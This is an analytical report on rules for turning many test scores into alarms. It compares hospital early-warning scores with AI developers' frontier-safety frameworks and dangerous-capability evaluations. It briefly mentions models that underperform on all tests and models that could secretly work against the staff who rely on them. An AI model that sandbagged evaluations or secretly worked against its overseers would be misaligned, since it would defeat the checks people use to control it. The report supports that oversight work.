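Suppose a developer runs three independent tests for each of eight dangers, 24 in all, and the alarm sounds when at least two of the three tests for any one danger are positive. Each test misfires on 5% of harmless models and detects its own danger 80% of the time. For a harmless model, at least two of the tests for a given danger misfire with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725%. Across all eight dangers, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.99275⁸, or 5.7%. When one danger is present, at least two of its tests detect it with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or 89.6%. False positives on the other seven dangers raise the chance that the alarm sounds to 90%.

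The table compares this rule with simpler ones that ignore which danger each test measures. The last column is for a broad danger that raises all 24 readings by 1:

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Detection of one danger | Detection of a broad danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 24 | 71% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Any 3 of 24 | 12% | 79% | 97% |
| Any 4 of 24 | 3% | 45% | 90% |
| 2 of 3 within any one danger | 5.7% | 90% | 77% |

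The 4-of-24 rule does badly on a single danger because only three tests respond to it, so the alarm also needs a false positive from at least one of the other 21. Requiring three votes instead of four removes the need for a false positive, but the rule still produces twice as many false alarms as voting within each danger and detects less. The flat votes are better only for the broad danger, where two moderately high scores in different domains are real evidence.

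Tightening the thresholds of the any-one rule doesn't close the gap. If the readings are normally distributed, lowering its false-alarm rate from 71% to 5.7% cuts its detection rate to 76%. A developer who has the actual scores can do better still by averaging the three tests of each danger and raising the alarm if any of the eight averages is too high. At the same false-alarm rate, this rule detects the danger 97% of the time.

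A third test for each danger takes more resources, but it is valuable. If each danger had only two tests and both had to agree, the false-alarm rate would be 2% and the detection rate only 65%.

The design has two weak points. First, tests of the same danger are the most likely to share a grader, a set-up or leaked questions, which can make their errors correlated. If the three tests' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the false-alarm rate rises from 5.7% to 19%. Second, the developer has to group the tests correctly. If a danger raises the score on only one of the three tests in its group, the group's vote detects it 8% of the time. This could happen if one biology test measures planning an experiment and the other two measure laboratory work, in which case the planning test needs its own group.

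### Screening first and confirming later

A developer can also save money by giving every model a cheap test in each domain and running an expensive one only where the model's score on the cheap test crosses a threshold. Several AI developers test in stages like this. The retest described earlier was a simple version, with the same error rates in both stages.

A model must fail both stages to set off the alarm, so if the errors are independent,

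overall detection rate = screen's detection rate × confirming test's detection rate

The overall detection rate can never exceed the screen's. If the screen misses a danger, the model doesn't get the confirming test that might have found it. For example, suppose the screen detects 80% of dangers and the confirming test detects 95% of those the screen flags. Together they detect 76%. A perfect confirming test would raise this only to 80%.

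Lowering the screen's threshold helps much more. Here the confirming test misfires 2% of the time, and the figures for detection count only alarms in the affected domain:

| Screen's threshold | Screen's detection rate | Expensive tests per harmless model | Overall detection rate | Overall false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 80% | 0.4 | 76% | 0.8% |
| 0.84 | 95% | 1.6 | 90% | 3.2% |
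| 0.16 | 99% | 3.5 | 94% | 6.8% |

The screen should therefore have a much lower threshold than a test that triggers the full response by itself. Its false alarms only lead to a second test, which corrects most of them, but no later test catches the cases it misses.

Those misses are also hard to notice. A developer who never runs the expensive test on models that pass the screen can't tell how many of them are dangerous. Testing a random tenth of them would raise detection by only about two percentage points, but it would give some evidence of how often the screen misses a dangerous model. If dangerous models are rare, though, even a large sample might contain none.

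### A high total or one extreme reading

An alarm that fires on either a high average or one high reading did well on both kinds of danger in the eight-domain example. That version divided the false-alarm rate equally between its two parts. A developer could instead keep the averaged-score rule as it is and add a trigger for extreme readings. The result depends heavily on what counts as extreme:

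| Added trigger | False-alarm rate | Detection of a narrow danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 28% |
| Any reading above 3 | 5.8% | 59% |
| Any reading above 2 | 19% | 88% |

Triggering the alarm when any one domain scores 3 doubles the detection of narrow dangers and adds less than one percentage point to the false-alarm rate, because harmless models rarely score that high in any domain. Lowering the trigger to 2 detects more dangers but nearly quadruples the original false-alarm rate. Hospitals have added a similar trigger to their own early-warning scores, with mixed results.

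### How hospitals turn vital signs into alarms

Nurses regularly measure patients' breathing, pulse, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen level and alertness. If these suggest that a patient is getting worse, staff call a doctor or an emergency team.

Some hospitals, especially in the United States and Australia, use single-parameter calling criteria, which are an any-one rule. Each vital sign has limits, such as 40 and 120 beats per minute for pulse, and one reading outside them is enough to call the team. Staff can also call because they are worried about the patient.

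British hospitals mostly use a total score. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians introduced in 2012, gives each of the six signs 0 to 3 points, depending on how abnormal it is. A patient receiving extra oxygen gets another 2, so the maximum is 20. A revised version, NEWS2, added a separate oxygen scale for some patients with lung disease and points for new confusion.

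Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues (2020), in *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients*, list the standard NEWS2 points beside the single-sign limits at Oslo University Hospital:

| Vital sign | 0 points | 3 points | Oslo's limits for calling a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more | below 8, above 40 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 91% or less | below 85% |
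| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 90 or less, 220 or more | below 90 |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 40 or less, 131 or more | below 35, above 130 |
| Alertness | alert | confused or not fully alert | deeply unconscious |
| Temperature | 36.1–38.0 °C | 35.0 °C or less | below 32 °C |

The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 2* (2017) calls for an urgent response at a total score of 5 or 6, and an urgent or emergency response by a team with critical-care skills at 7 or more. A patient with 22 breaths per minute, an oxygen saturation of 95% and a pulse of 115 scores 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 points, though none of these readings is extreme.

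The total can miss a single extreme sign. Each sign contributes at most 3 points, so a patient breathing 45 times a minute with otherwise normal signs would never reach 5. The College therefore added a rule that a score of 3 in any one sign triggers an urgent review by ward staff, so the complete system responds to either a high total or one extreme sign.

### Totals against single signs

The broadest test of single-sign rules used records from one hospital in Portsmouth, England. Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of the ability of the physiological components*, applied NEWS and 44 sets of calling criteria to 2.2 million sets of vital signs from about 104,000 admissions. They checked which patients died, had a cardiac arrest or unexpectedly went to intensive care within 24 hours.

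A NEWS threshold of 7 detected 44.5% of these events, with a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. The 44 sets of calling criteria detected between 19.6% and 71.2%, with false-alarm rates from 1.5% to 28.5%. Some sets detected more events than NEWS did at 7, but always with more false alarms. All 44 sets fell below the ROC curve that Smith and colleagues drew for NEWS, which means that NEWS detected more events than any of them at the same false-alarm rate.

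This is strong evidence for totals because it covers many versions of the alternative rule. But it comes from a single hospital, and some of the researchers had helped to develop or validate NEWS. They also left out calls based on staff concern, which both systems allow and can account for a large share of calls.

A much larger American study found a similar advantage. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared NEWS with several other systems on 1.49 million stays at 28 hospitals in California and Illinois. One of these systems was Between the Flags, an Australian set of single-sign criteria. For predicting death, NEWS had an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 in California and 0.86 in Illinois, while Between the Flags had 0.73 and 0.74. This area is the chance that a patient who died had a higher score than one who survived,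 with ties counting as half.

Part of this gap may come from the measure, because a rule with only a few possible results produces many ties, which lower the area. In Oslo, the full NEWS2 scale had an area of 0.756 for predicting critical care in the emergency department, but turning it into a yes-or-no alarm lowered the area to between 0.67 and 0.69, depending on the threshold. Liu and colleagues also used each patient's highest score before the event, or over the whole stay if no event occurred, so their figures don't show how well one reading predicts the next 24 hours.

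The Oslo study compared NEWS2 with the hospital's own single-sign limits in 1,586 emergency patients. A NEWS2 score above 6 predicted death better, with an area under the curve of 0.62 compared with 0.57 for the single-sign limits. The differences in predicting admission to intensive care and critical care in the emergency department were not statistically significant.

After adjusting for age, illness and other factors, Engebretsen and colleagues found that patients outside a single-sign limit had 3.3 times the odds of needing critical care in the department, compared with 2.3 to 2.6 times for patients who met NEWS2 thresholds. The researchers suggest many of the patients outside a single-sign limit had trouble in only one organ, so they got few NEWS2 points despite needing immediate treatment. About one in seven had come in with acute poisoning, for example.

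However, staff had already used the single-sign limits to help decide which patients went to a resuscitation room with a full team, where critical care was easier to give. This could make the limits look better than they were. The study also excluded many patients whose records lacked a reading needed for NEWS2.

### The case for single signs

The strongest claims for single signs come from a federal hospital in North Chicago, where nurses call the intensive-care team if a patient has any one of 14 warning signs. Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues reviewed 182 such calls in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (2025). They calculated that only 5.5% of the patients would have reached 7 points on NEWS, yet 67% moved to a higher level of care. Of the 58 who went to intensive care, only six would have reached 7.

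Gazmuri and colleagues gave each patient the maximum points for the sign that had prompted the call, but didn't add points for other signs that were mildly abnormal. Three-quarters of the calls involved only one sign, which could add at most 3 points, or 5 if it also involved extra oxygen, so those patients couldn't have reached 7 on this calculation, however ill they were.

The study also included only patients who had triggered the single-sign system, so it can't show how many other patients deteriorated without a call, or how many of those NEWS would have detected. The team that ran the system had a say in whether patients were moved, and nearly half of the moves were to the emergency department, mostly from the hospital's nursing home.

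The hospital had three cardiac arrests in 3,554 admissions, or 0.8 per 1,000, compared with 1.4 to 11.8 per 1,000 in a study of other veterans' hospitals. This is encouraging, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only three arrests. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.5 per 1,000.

The study is better evidence for watching more signs. Almost half of the signs that prompted calls had no equivalent in NEWS, and the second most common was a nurse's concern about the patient's condition. The hospital also sent someone to the bedside within 10 minutes, without waiting for a nurse to enter readings into a computer.

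### Counting abnormal signs

Hospitals have tried k-of-n rules too. Two that doctors use for serious infections are SIRS, which requires at least two of four signs of inflammation, and qSOFA, which requires two of three signs of organ trouble. Liu and colleagues compared both with NEWS at thresholds that gave similar detection rates or similar numbers of alarms:

| Rule | Patients flagged | Deaths detected |
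|---|---|---|
| SIRS, at least 2 of 4 | 50% | 86–87% |
| NEWS, 6 or more | 36–37% | 87–89% |
| qSOFA, at least 2 of 3 | 13–16% | 59–63% |
| NEWS, 8 or more | 16% | 72–74% |

NEWS did better in both comparisons, but it also uses more vital signs than either alternative, so the difference isn't due to the rule alone.

Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Can binary early warning scores perform as well*, using the same signs for both alarms. They scored each part of NEWS as 0 if normal and 1 if at all abnormal. They then compared an alarm at three abnormal parts out of seven with the usual alarm at a total of 5, using 1.56 million sets of readings from Portsmouth.

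| Rule | Readings that trigger an alarm | Patients triggering per day | Adverse events preceded by an alarm within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS total of 5 or more | 10.2% | 118 | 92.6% |
| At least 3 of 7 abnormal | 11.8% | 145 | 93.1% |

The count detected about as many events as NEWS, with 15% more alarms. It separated high-risk from low-risk patients better than every other published score tested except NEWS. The main information seems to be which signs are outside the normal range, rather than how far outside they are. A count is also easier to work out on paper, where nurses often make mistakes adding up points, but this doesn't help a hospital that calculates scores by computer.

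The result fits the earlier calculations for broad dangers. A patient in serious trouble usually has several abnormal signs, so requiring three loses little.

### The price of the extra trigger

Adding a trigger for one extreme sign should catch some of the patients that a total misses. In *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues measured how many, using 942,887 sets of readings from 45,678 stays at the Portsmouth hospital in 2010 and 2011:

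| Rule | Calls to a doctor per day | Adverse events detected per day | Share of events detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 220 | 2.99 | 93.6% |
| Total of 5 or more, or 3 in any sign | 307 | 3.08 | 96.3% |

The trigger increased calls by 40% and the number of events detected by 3%, which is roughly 1,000 extra calls for each extra event. The total alone produced about 74 calls per event. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that the extra work was out of proportion to the benefit.

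The total score missed 6.4% of events, and the trigger caught about two-fifths of those. By the rule used earlier, adding the trigger would be worthwhile if a missed event were more than about 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary call. A hospital with busy doctors might reasonably reject that ratio, but someone worried about an AI-assisted pandemic might accept it.

The trigger performed poorly partly because 3 points on one sign didn't indicate enough danger. The odds of an adverse event were about a quarter as high for a patient with a total of 3, all from one sign, as for a patient with a total of 5. The only exception was a temperature of 35 °C or below, which carried a higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total of 5. Jarvis and colleagues suggest setting more extreme limits for each sign, perhaps where the risk equals that of a total of 5. This is the same remedy as raising the trigger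 from 2 to 3 in the eight-domain example.

The study may underestimate the trigger's value. During that period, the hospital required staff to call for help only at a total score of 6 but encouraged them to call whenever they were worried. A single alarming sign may have prompted a call and treatment that prevented the adverse event, making it look as though the patient had never been in danger.

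A hospital that wants to detect more events could lower the threshold for the total instead. Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, provide the figures to compare the two options. They used about 259,000 readings from a Birmingham hospital, taking only the first of each patient's day, and counted deaths and intensive-care admissions in the following 24 hours:

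| Rule | Alarms | Events detected, out of 580 | Extra alarms per extra event, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 13,793 | 268 | – |
| Total of 5 or more, or 3 in any sign | 21,833 | 288 | 402 |
| Total of 4 or more | 26,484 | 318 | 254 |

Lowering the total score needed for an alarm detected more events than using the single-sign trigger, with fewer extra alarms per event. If these results hold elsewhere, the single-sign trigger isn't the best use of additional staff time, at least with its current limits.

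In a study of frail older patients, the single-sign trigger seemed to cause far fewer extra alarms for each extra event it detected. Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, followed 511 patients with a median age of 85 on geriatric wards in three Belgian hospitals. They tested a version of NEWS with different limits for older people and an added score for pain. On a ward with 24 beds, adding the single-sign trigger to an alarm set at a total score of 5 would detect about one more event every 10 days and cause about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false. For ordinary NEWS, their figures work out to 10 or 11 extra alarms per extra event.

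The Belgian study differs from the Portsmouth one mostly in what it counted as an event. Of its 348 events, 317 were urgent treatments, such as antibiotics or fluids, and only 31 were unexpected deaths, transfers to intensive care or similar units, or changes to palliative care. Any alarm looks more accurate when events are common, as Bayes' rule predicts. The sample was also small, and the doctors who recorded the events were investigators in the study, although they didn't see the scores while treating patients.

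Baeyens and colleagues still recommended leaving the trigger out of the main alarm. They advised nurses who see one extreme sign to measure all the vital signs again immediately, which makes the trigger a screen followed by a quick confirming test.

### Nurses as the confirming test

Other hospitals also let staff overrule the score. According to *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, hospitals may let senior ward nurses cancel a NEWS2 alert, for instance when the patient already has a treatment plan. Nurses can also call for help when a patient's total is below 5. Being able to call for help matters more for safety than being able to cancel alerts, because it gives patients the score has missed another way to reach a doctor.

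Pankhurst and colleagues describe a more elaborate version at Kaiser Permanente, an American hospital group. An algorithm combined vital signs with laboratory results and existing illnesses, and its threshold produced only 2.8 alerts per 100 patients per day. Specially trained nurses reviewed each alert remotely before contacting the ward, which protected hospital staff from alarm fatigue. Patients the system flagged were less likely to die within 30 days. The algorithm, the threshold and the nurses all differed from NEWS2, so we can't tell how much the second stage contributed to the improvement.

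### Predicting deaths and preventing them

A score that predicts deaths well may still not prevent them. Cochrane's 2021 review, *Checklists and specialist teams to recognise and manage sick people in hospital*, found four randomised trials with 455,226 participants. They suggested that warning systems and response teams make little or no difference to deaths in hospital, though Cochrane rated this evidence as low-certainty. One large trial measured deaths, unexpected cardiac arrests and unplanned intensive-care admissions together and found an odds ratio of 0.98, or almost no effect. Cochrane rated that evidence as moderate-certainty.

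A newer review by Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, combined 11 studies and found that the odds of death were 21% lower with NEWS or NEWS2. But the benefit came from studies that compared a hospital before and after it introduced the score, without a control group, so deaths could have fallen for other reasons, such as the season. The one randomised trial and the two studies with comparison groups found no difference. When Scott and colleagues removed studies reported only in conference abstracts, the overall reduction shrank to 9% and was no longer statistically significant.

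*Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) also found, across 21 reviews, that the scores predicted deaths in the next day or two well but had an uncertain effect on patients' outcomes.

One likely reason is that staff don't always respond as the protocol requires. Scott and colleagues cite research in which fear, hierarchy and low confidence kept staff from calling for help. They found that deaths fell more where hospitals introduced NEWS as part of a package, often with set procedures for calling a response team, but this comparison also relies mostly on weak studies. Another possible reason is that doctors and nurses were already noticing most of these patients without a score.

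These trials compared hospitals with and without warning systems, so they don't show whether a total score saves more lives than single-sign criteria. They give AI developers a reason to rehearse the response to an alarm and check that people carry it out, since better detection alone may not improve outcomes.

### Why totals suit patients better than AI models

Totals work well in hospitals largely because a failing organ affects several vital signs. A serious infection can raise the temperature, pulse and breathing rate and lower the blood pressure before any of them becomes extreme. Smith and colleagues give this as a likely reason why NEWS outperformed the calling criteria. It also explains why so few events were left for the extra trigger to detect in Portsmouth, where the total already detected 93.6%.

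AI capabilities also often rise together, but an advance in virology need not affect hacking or manipulation the way an infection affects the pulse. A trigger for any single extreme score can therefore catch far more cases missed by an average of AI test scores than cases missed by a hospital's total. NEWS also prevents normal signs from offsetting an abnormal one, because a normal sign scores zero and no sign can score less.

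Hospitals also have enough bad outcomes to learn from. In the Portsmouth data for the count of abnormal signs, 2,301 stays over 19 months included a death, cardiac arrest or unexpected intensive-care admission within 24 hours of a reading. Researchers can use such records to check whether risk rises with each extra point. It does for NEWS, roughly doubling with each point between 3 and 5. AI developers have too few confirmed cases of dangerous models to check whether 3 points for virology and 2 for hacking are as worrying as 5 points spread over other domains.

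A hospital can tolerate a missed warning more easily than an AI developer can, because another reading will follow within hours. In Portsmouth, a randomly chosen reading detected 70% of the events that followed within a day, but 93% of events had at least one alarm in the preceding 24 hours. Patients in Birmingham had an average of 4.5 readings a day. A developer may assess a model only a few times before release, and repeating the same tests won't help if the model underperforms on all of them. Once the developer releases the model's weights (the files needed to run it), it can't take them back if a later test finds the danger.

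A doctor who answers a NEWS alarm can examine the patient to find out which organ is failing, so the total doesn't need to identify it. But AI safeguards usually have to match the danger. Filters that block questions about biological viruses don't stop a cyber attack, so a developer who receives only a total still has to look at the separate scores before choosing a response.

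## How AI developers combine their test results

Most large AI developers publish safety frameworks that explain how they will handle models with dangerous abilities. Developers assess each danger separately under these frameworks, so a high virology score can lead to new safeguards even if the model's hacking scores are unremarkable. The rules for combining several tests of the same danger vary much more. Since 2024, Anthropic has gradually moved from fixed rules to expert judgment in its decisions.

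### One danger is enough

Meta's 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to a 2025 framework, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. In each area, Meta describes catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could produce them. The framework uses an any-one rule. If a model would "substantially contribute" to at least one of these scenarios, Meta plans to develop or release it only with safeguards that it has put in place and checked.

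OpenAI uses an any-one rule. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a "High" rating in any one of biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks or AI self-improvement is enough to require safeguards. An earlier version used a model's highest category rating as its overall rating. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low in three other categories, so its overall rating was medium. Google sets alert thresholds for particular capability levels, so crossing one starts a review regardless of the model's results in other domains.

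Anthropic also uses an any-one rule within a single domain, automated AI research. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because of automated research. Either can happen without the other. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a case in which AI carries out all the research while people still choose its direction. Progress could then speed up enormously even though the model hadn't replaced everyone.

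The conditions in such a rule can change while the rule stays the same. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, reproduces the October 2024 version, in which a model met the first condition if it could do the work of one entry-level researcher. Anthropic split the two conditions into separate levels in March 2025 and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy sets a much higher bar, replacing every researcher rather than a junior one. However, it also has a separate threshold for models that staff rely on heavily and that could secretly work against them, and Anthropic believes that several past models meet it.

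In the eight-domain example, one alarm covered everything. Under these frameworks, a developer with separate safeguards for each danger has eight alarms, each with its own response. With thresholds at 1.645, a harmless model still has a 34% chance of setting off at least one of them, but the result might be an unnecessary filter on biology questions rather than a delay to the whole release. Because each false alarm does less harm, the developer can reasonably accept more of them.

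### When every step has to be present

Meta's 2025 framework used a stricter rule within each threat scenario. Meta listed the abilities needed to carry out the scenario (enabling capabilities) and considered whether the model had all of them. Meta reasoned that an attack has to succeed at every step, so a model that can't help with one step can't deliver the attack.

But, as noted earlier, people can supply abilities that a model lacks, so an attacker may need help with only one step. Suppose an attack has five steps. Without AI, the attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of four steps but only a 1% chance at the fifth:

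| What the model does | Steps it helps with | Attacker's chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 5 | 0.7% |
| Makes the four easier steps certain | 4 of 5 | 1% |
| Raises the hard step to 50% | 1 of 5 | 33% |
| Both | 5 of 5 | 50% |

A rule that requires all five abilities misses the model that helps only with the hard step, although that model makes the attack about 50 times as likely to succeed. A rule that requires four would still miss it, and would also set off the alarm for the model that helps with the four easier steps, even though that model makes almost no difference to the attacker.

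No rule that only counts abilities can solve this problem, because it counts the hard step the same as the easy ones. The developer has to estimate how likely the attacker is to succeed with the model and without it. Anthropic does something similar when it measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2023.

Meta's current framework is better in this respect. The 2025 version covered models that would "uniquely enable" a scenario, whereas the current one also covers models that would contribute substantially to it. Meta also screens models for enabling capabilities, so if a model becomes good enough at coding, Meta tests it for cyber attack capabilities. As with any screen, the level that triggers those tests should be low.

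Meta has no fixed set of tests for every model because, it says, the science is still developing. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level after reviewing the results, and either of them can approve a release. This lets Meta replace an outdated test quickly, but it also means no one can calculate the alarm's false-alarm rate or detection rate in advance.

### Three of five tasks, with ten tries at each

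In 2024, Anthropic had a more precise rule for dangerous autonomy, called the "yellow line", which applied an any-one rule to each task and a k-of-n rule across tasks. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one attempt in ten. It crossed the yellow line if it passed at least half of the five tasks, which in practice meant three.

If testers make ten attempts at each task and the model has the same chance of success every time, the rule works out as follows:

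| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that a task counts | Chance of crossing the line | Chance of crossing with one attempt per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |

The repeated attempts make the line very sensitive, so a model that fails nine attempts in ten still crosses it 77% of the time. The vote across tasks usually stops much weaker models from crossing it. A model with a 1% success rate per attempt crosses it 0.8% of the time, compared with 39% if passing one task were enough.

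A model that always solved two of the tasks and never solved the other three would not cross the threshold. That may be acceptable for autonomy, which probably depends on several abilities at once.

A "one in ten" rule also needs to specify the number of attempts. A model with a 5% success rate would reach the threshold 32% of the time if testers required one success in ten attempts at each task, but only 0.02% of the time if they required ten successes in 100 attempts.

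Whether the yellow line was a binding trigger is disputed. If the five tasks were part of the policy, Anthropic had to act when a model passed three of them, and could replace them only by amending the policy. If they were placeholders, it could switch to better tests at any time. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic said it had replaced the placeholder tasks and that the new tests gave a stronger assessment. It acknowledged that the policy was ambiguous and could be read as requiring an amendment first.

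The review also found problems that a clearer trigger wouldn't have solved. Some tests hadn't used basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts, so they may have underestimated the models. The policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic hadn't designed the tests in one domain to provide it. Anthropic said its methods couldn't predict with confidence how much a model's abilities would grow with a sixfold increase.

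### The rules applied to Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, includes enough results to try the rules on a real model. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons. CB-2 applies to models that could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

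Anthropic ran three automated evaluations relevant to CB-1:

| Evaluation | Result | Mark for notable capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | above 0.80 |
| Virology quiz with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| DNA-screening test | met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | all criteria for 10 of 10 |

The any-one rule fires on these results, and so does a 2-of-3 rule. An all-of-3 rule doesn't, because of the DNA-screening test.

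The result of an averaged-score rule depends on how we put the three evaluations on one scale. Dividing each result by its mark gives about 1.05 for the virology tasks, 2.62 for the quiz and 0.1 for the DNA-screening test. The average is 1.26, mostly because of the quiz, so an alarm set at 1 would fire. If we cap each ratio at 1, the average falls to 0.7 and the alarm would not fire.

The lower of the two virology scores is only 0.01 above its mark, and a software change can move a score by more than that. When Anthropic updated the quiz to work with newer models, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. This didn't matter because both were far above 0.221. A change of the same size on the virology task could have put Mythos 5.1 below the mark.

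The DNA-screening test uses a strict all-of rule. A model reaches the lower of the test's two levels of concern only if it meets five criteria for all ten pathogens using at least one method. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting the criteria for each pathogen would reach that level only 35% of the time. Failing to reach the lower level is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, although Mythos 5.1 fell far short, meeting the criteria for one pathogen out of ten.

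Anthropic says this test's automatic grader may reject approaches that could work and accept some that would not. The company is also increasingly concerned that the results are weak evidence of whether a design would work in reality, and it plans to drop the test from future cards. That would leave two evaluations, both above their marks, so even an all-of rule would trigger the alarm. The choice of tests can therefore affect the alarm as much as the choice of rule.

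Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities. It said the model may cross the threshold, but did not claim that the tests proved this. Its main reason was that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models it had already treated this way as a precaution. In effect, Anthropic carried over the alarm from an earlier model and kept the safeguards in place.

### The same pattern with the opposite decision

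The evidence on CB-2 was also mixed, but here Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold:

| Evidence | What it found |
|---|---|
| Two automated tests of predicting and designing biological sequences | Above Anthropic's first mark on both |
| Exercise comparing generalists with specialists, both using the model | Graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart |
| Expert testers | None rated the model as equal to a world-leading expert |

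If the first two results count as warnings, an any-one or 2-of-3 rule would trigger the alarm, but an all-of-3 rule would not. Anthropic's decision matched the two more sensitive rules for CB-1 and the all-of-3 rule for CB-2.

The model did well on the automated tests, and in one it scored better than three-quarters of 57 human participants from the top of the American job market. But Anthropic considers high scores necessary but not sufficient to establish the danger, because the tests measure only one of the abilities a weapons developer would need. A low score could therefore help to rule out the danger.

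In the exercise, five teams planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, though specialists still noticed technical details that the model missed. Five teams are too few to measure the remaining gap.

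Anthropic gave the most weight to its expert testers, who rated the model's help from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. The chemistry ratings averaged 2, which was also the median among the biology experts. If the warning threshold were 3, the chemistry ratings would trigger an any-one rule or a 2-of-3 rule but not an averaged-score rule. Anthropic was looking for a 4, the level of a world-leading expert, but no tester has yet given any model that rating.

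The testers also found four weaknesses that Anthropic considers disqualifying: few original ideas, poor strategic judgment, misleading accounts of published research and badly calibrated technical advice. If each is disqualifying by itself, a model must overcome all four to cross the threshold. A team that already has good strategic judgment might not need it from the model, just as the attacker needs help with only one step. That objection is weaker here, because originality and judgment are much of what a rare expert contributes.

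Anthropic reduced the harm a mistake could do by restricting access to some biology research abilities anyway, as it had done for Mythos 5. In its June 2026 card for that model, Anthropic described the CB-2 decision as much less clear than for previous models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. Extra safeguards are a sensible response to such doubt, but they mean that the formal threshold no longer marks the point at which Anthropic acts.

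### What a saturated test does to an alarm

Mythos 5.1 also set off a warning that Anthropic decided not to count. In a test of its ability to run online influence campaigns, a version without safety training scored in the range associated with the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people.

Whether this was right depends on how other models score. If models that can't manipulate people in reality score just as high, the result is no evidence of danger. But if only the newest models score that high, the result may be what the test was meant to detect. "Saturated" means that scores are near the top of the scale, which could be because the test is too easy or because the models have become dangerous.

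As with the virology questions described earlier, a saturated indicator leaves an any-one alarm permanently on, and it distorts the other rules too. In the eight-domain example, suppose the manipulation indicator is stuck at 3 for every model, while the other seven work as before. The rules, with their thresholds unchanged, then perform as follows:

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Detection of a narrow danger in one of the other domains |
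|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 100% | 100% |
| 2-of-8 | 30% | 94% |
| 3-of-8 | 4% | 24% |
| Averaged-score | 27% | 69% |

The 2-of-8 rule now acts as an any-one rule for the other seven indicators, because one of the two indicators it needs is always on. If a second indicator saturated, the 2-of-8 alarm would also stay on permanently. The average still responds to the other domains, but the stuck reading has moved it closer to the threshold and made false alarms five times as common.

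The simplest fix is to treat the saturated domain as one where the alarm has already gone off. The developer keeps the safeguards for that domain on and applies the any-one rule to the other seven domains, which brings the false-alarm rate back to 30%, or to 5% with stricter thresholds. Anthropic does something close to this with CB-1. The approach works well as long as the safeguards are strong enough for future models.

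However, the domain then needs a second, higher threshold to show when those safeguards are no longer enough, and that threshold needs tests that today's models can still fail. Such tests are becoming scarce. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, and the company didn't run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied instead on staff who had used the model every day and on measures of how fast the company's research was progressing.

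### From ruling out danger to weighing the evidence

The policy Anthropic adopted in May 2025 required specified safeguards for any model that crossed a capability threshold. The company looked for "rule-out" tests, on which a low score would show that a model was safely below the threshold, and "rule-in" tests, on which a high score would show that it was above.

To rule out a danger with several tests, a developer needs low scores on all of them. If it adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out the danger, one high score is enough to trigger them, so it is using an any-one rule. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could help novices make biological weapons, although it had not established that the model could do so.

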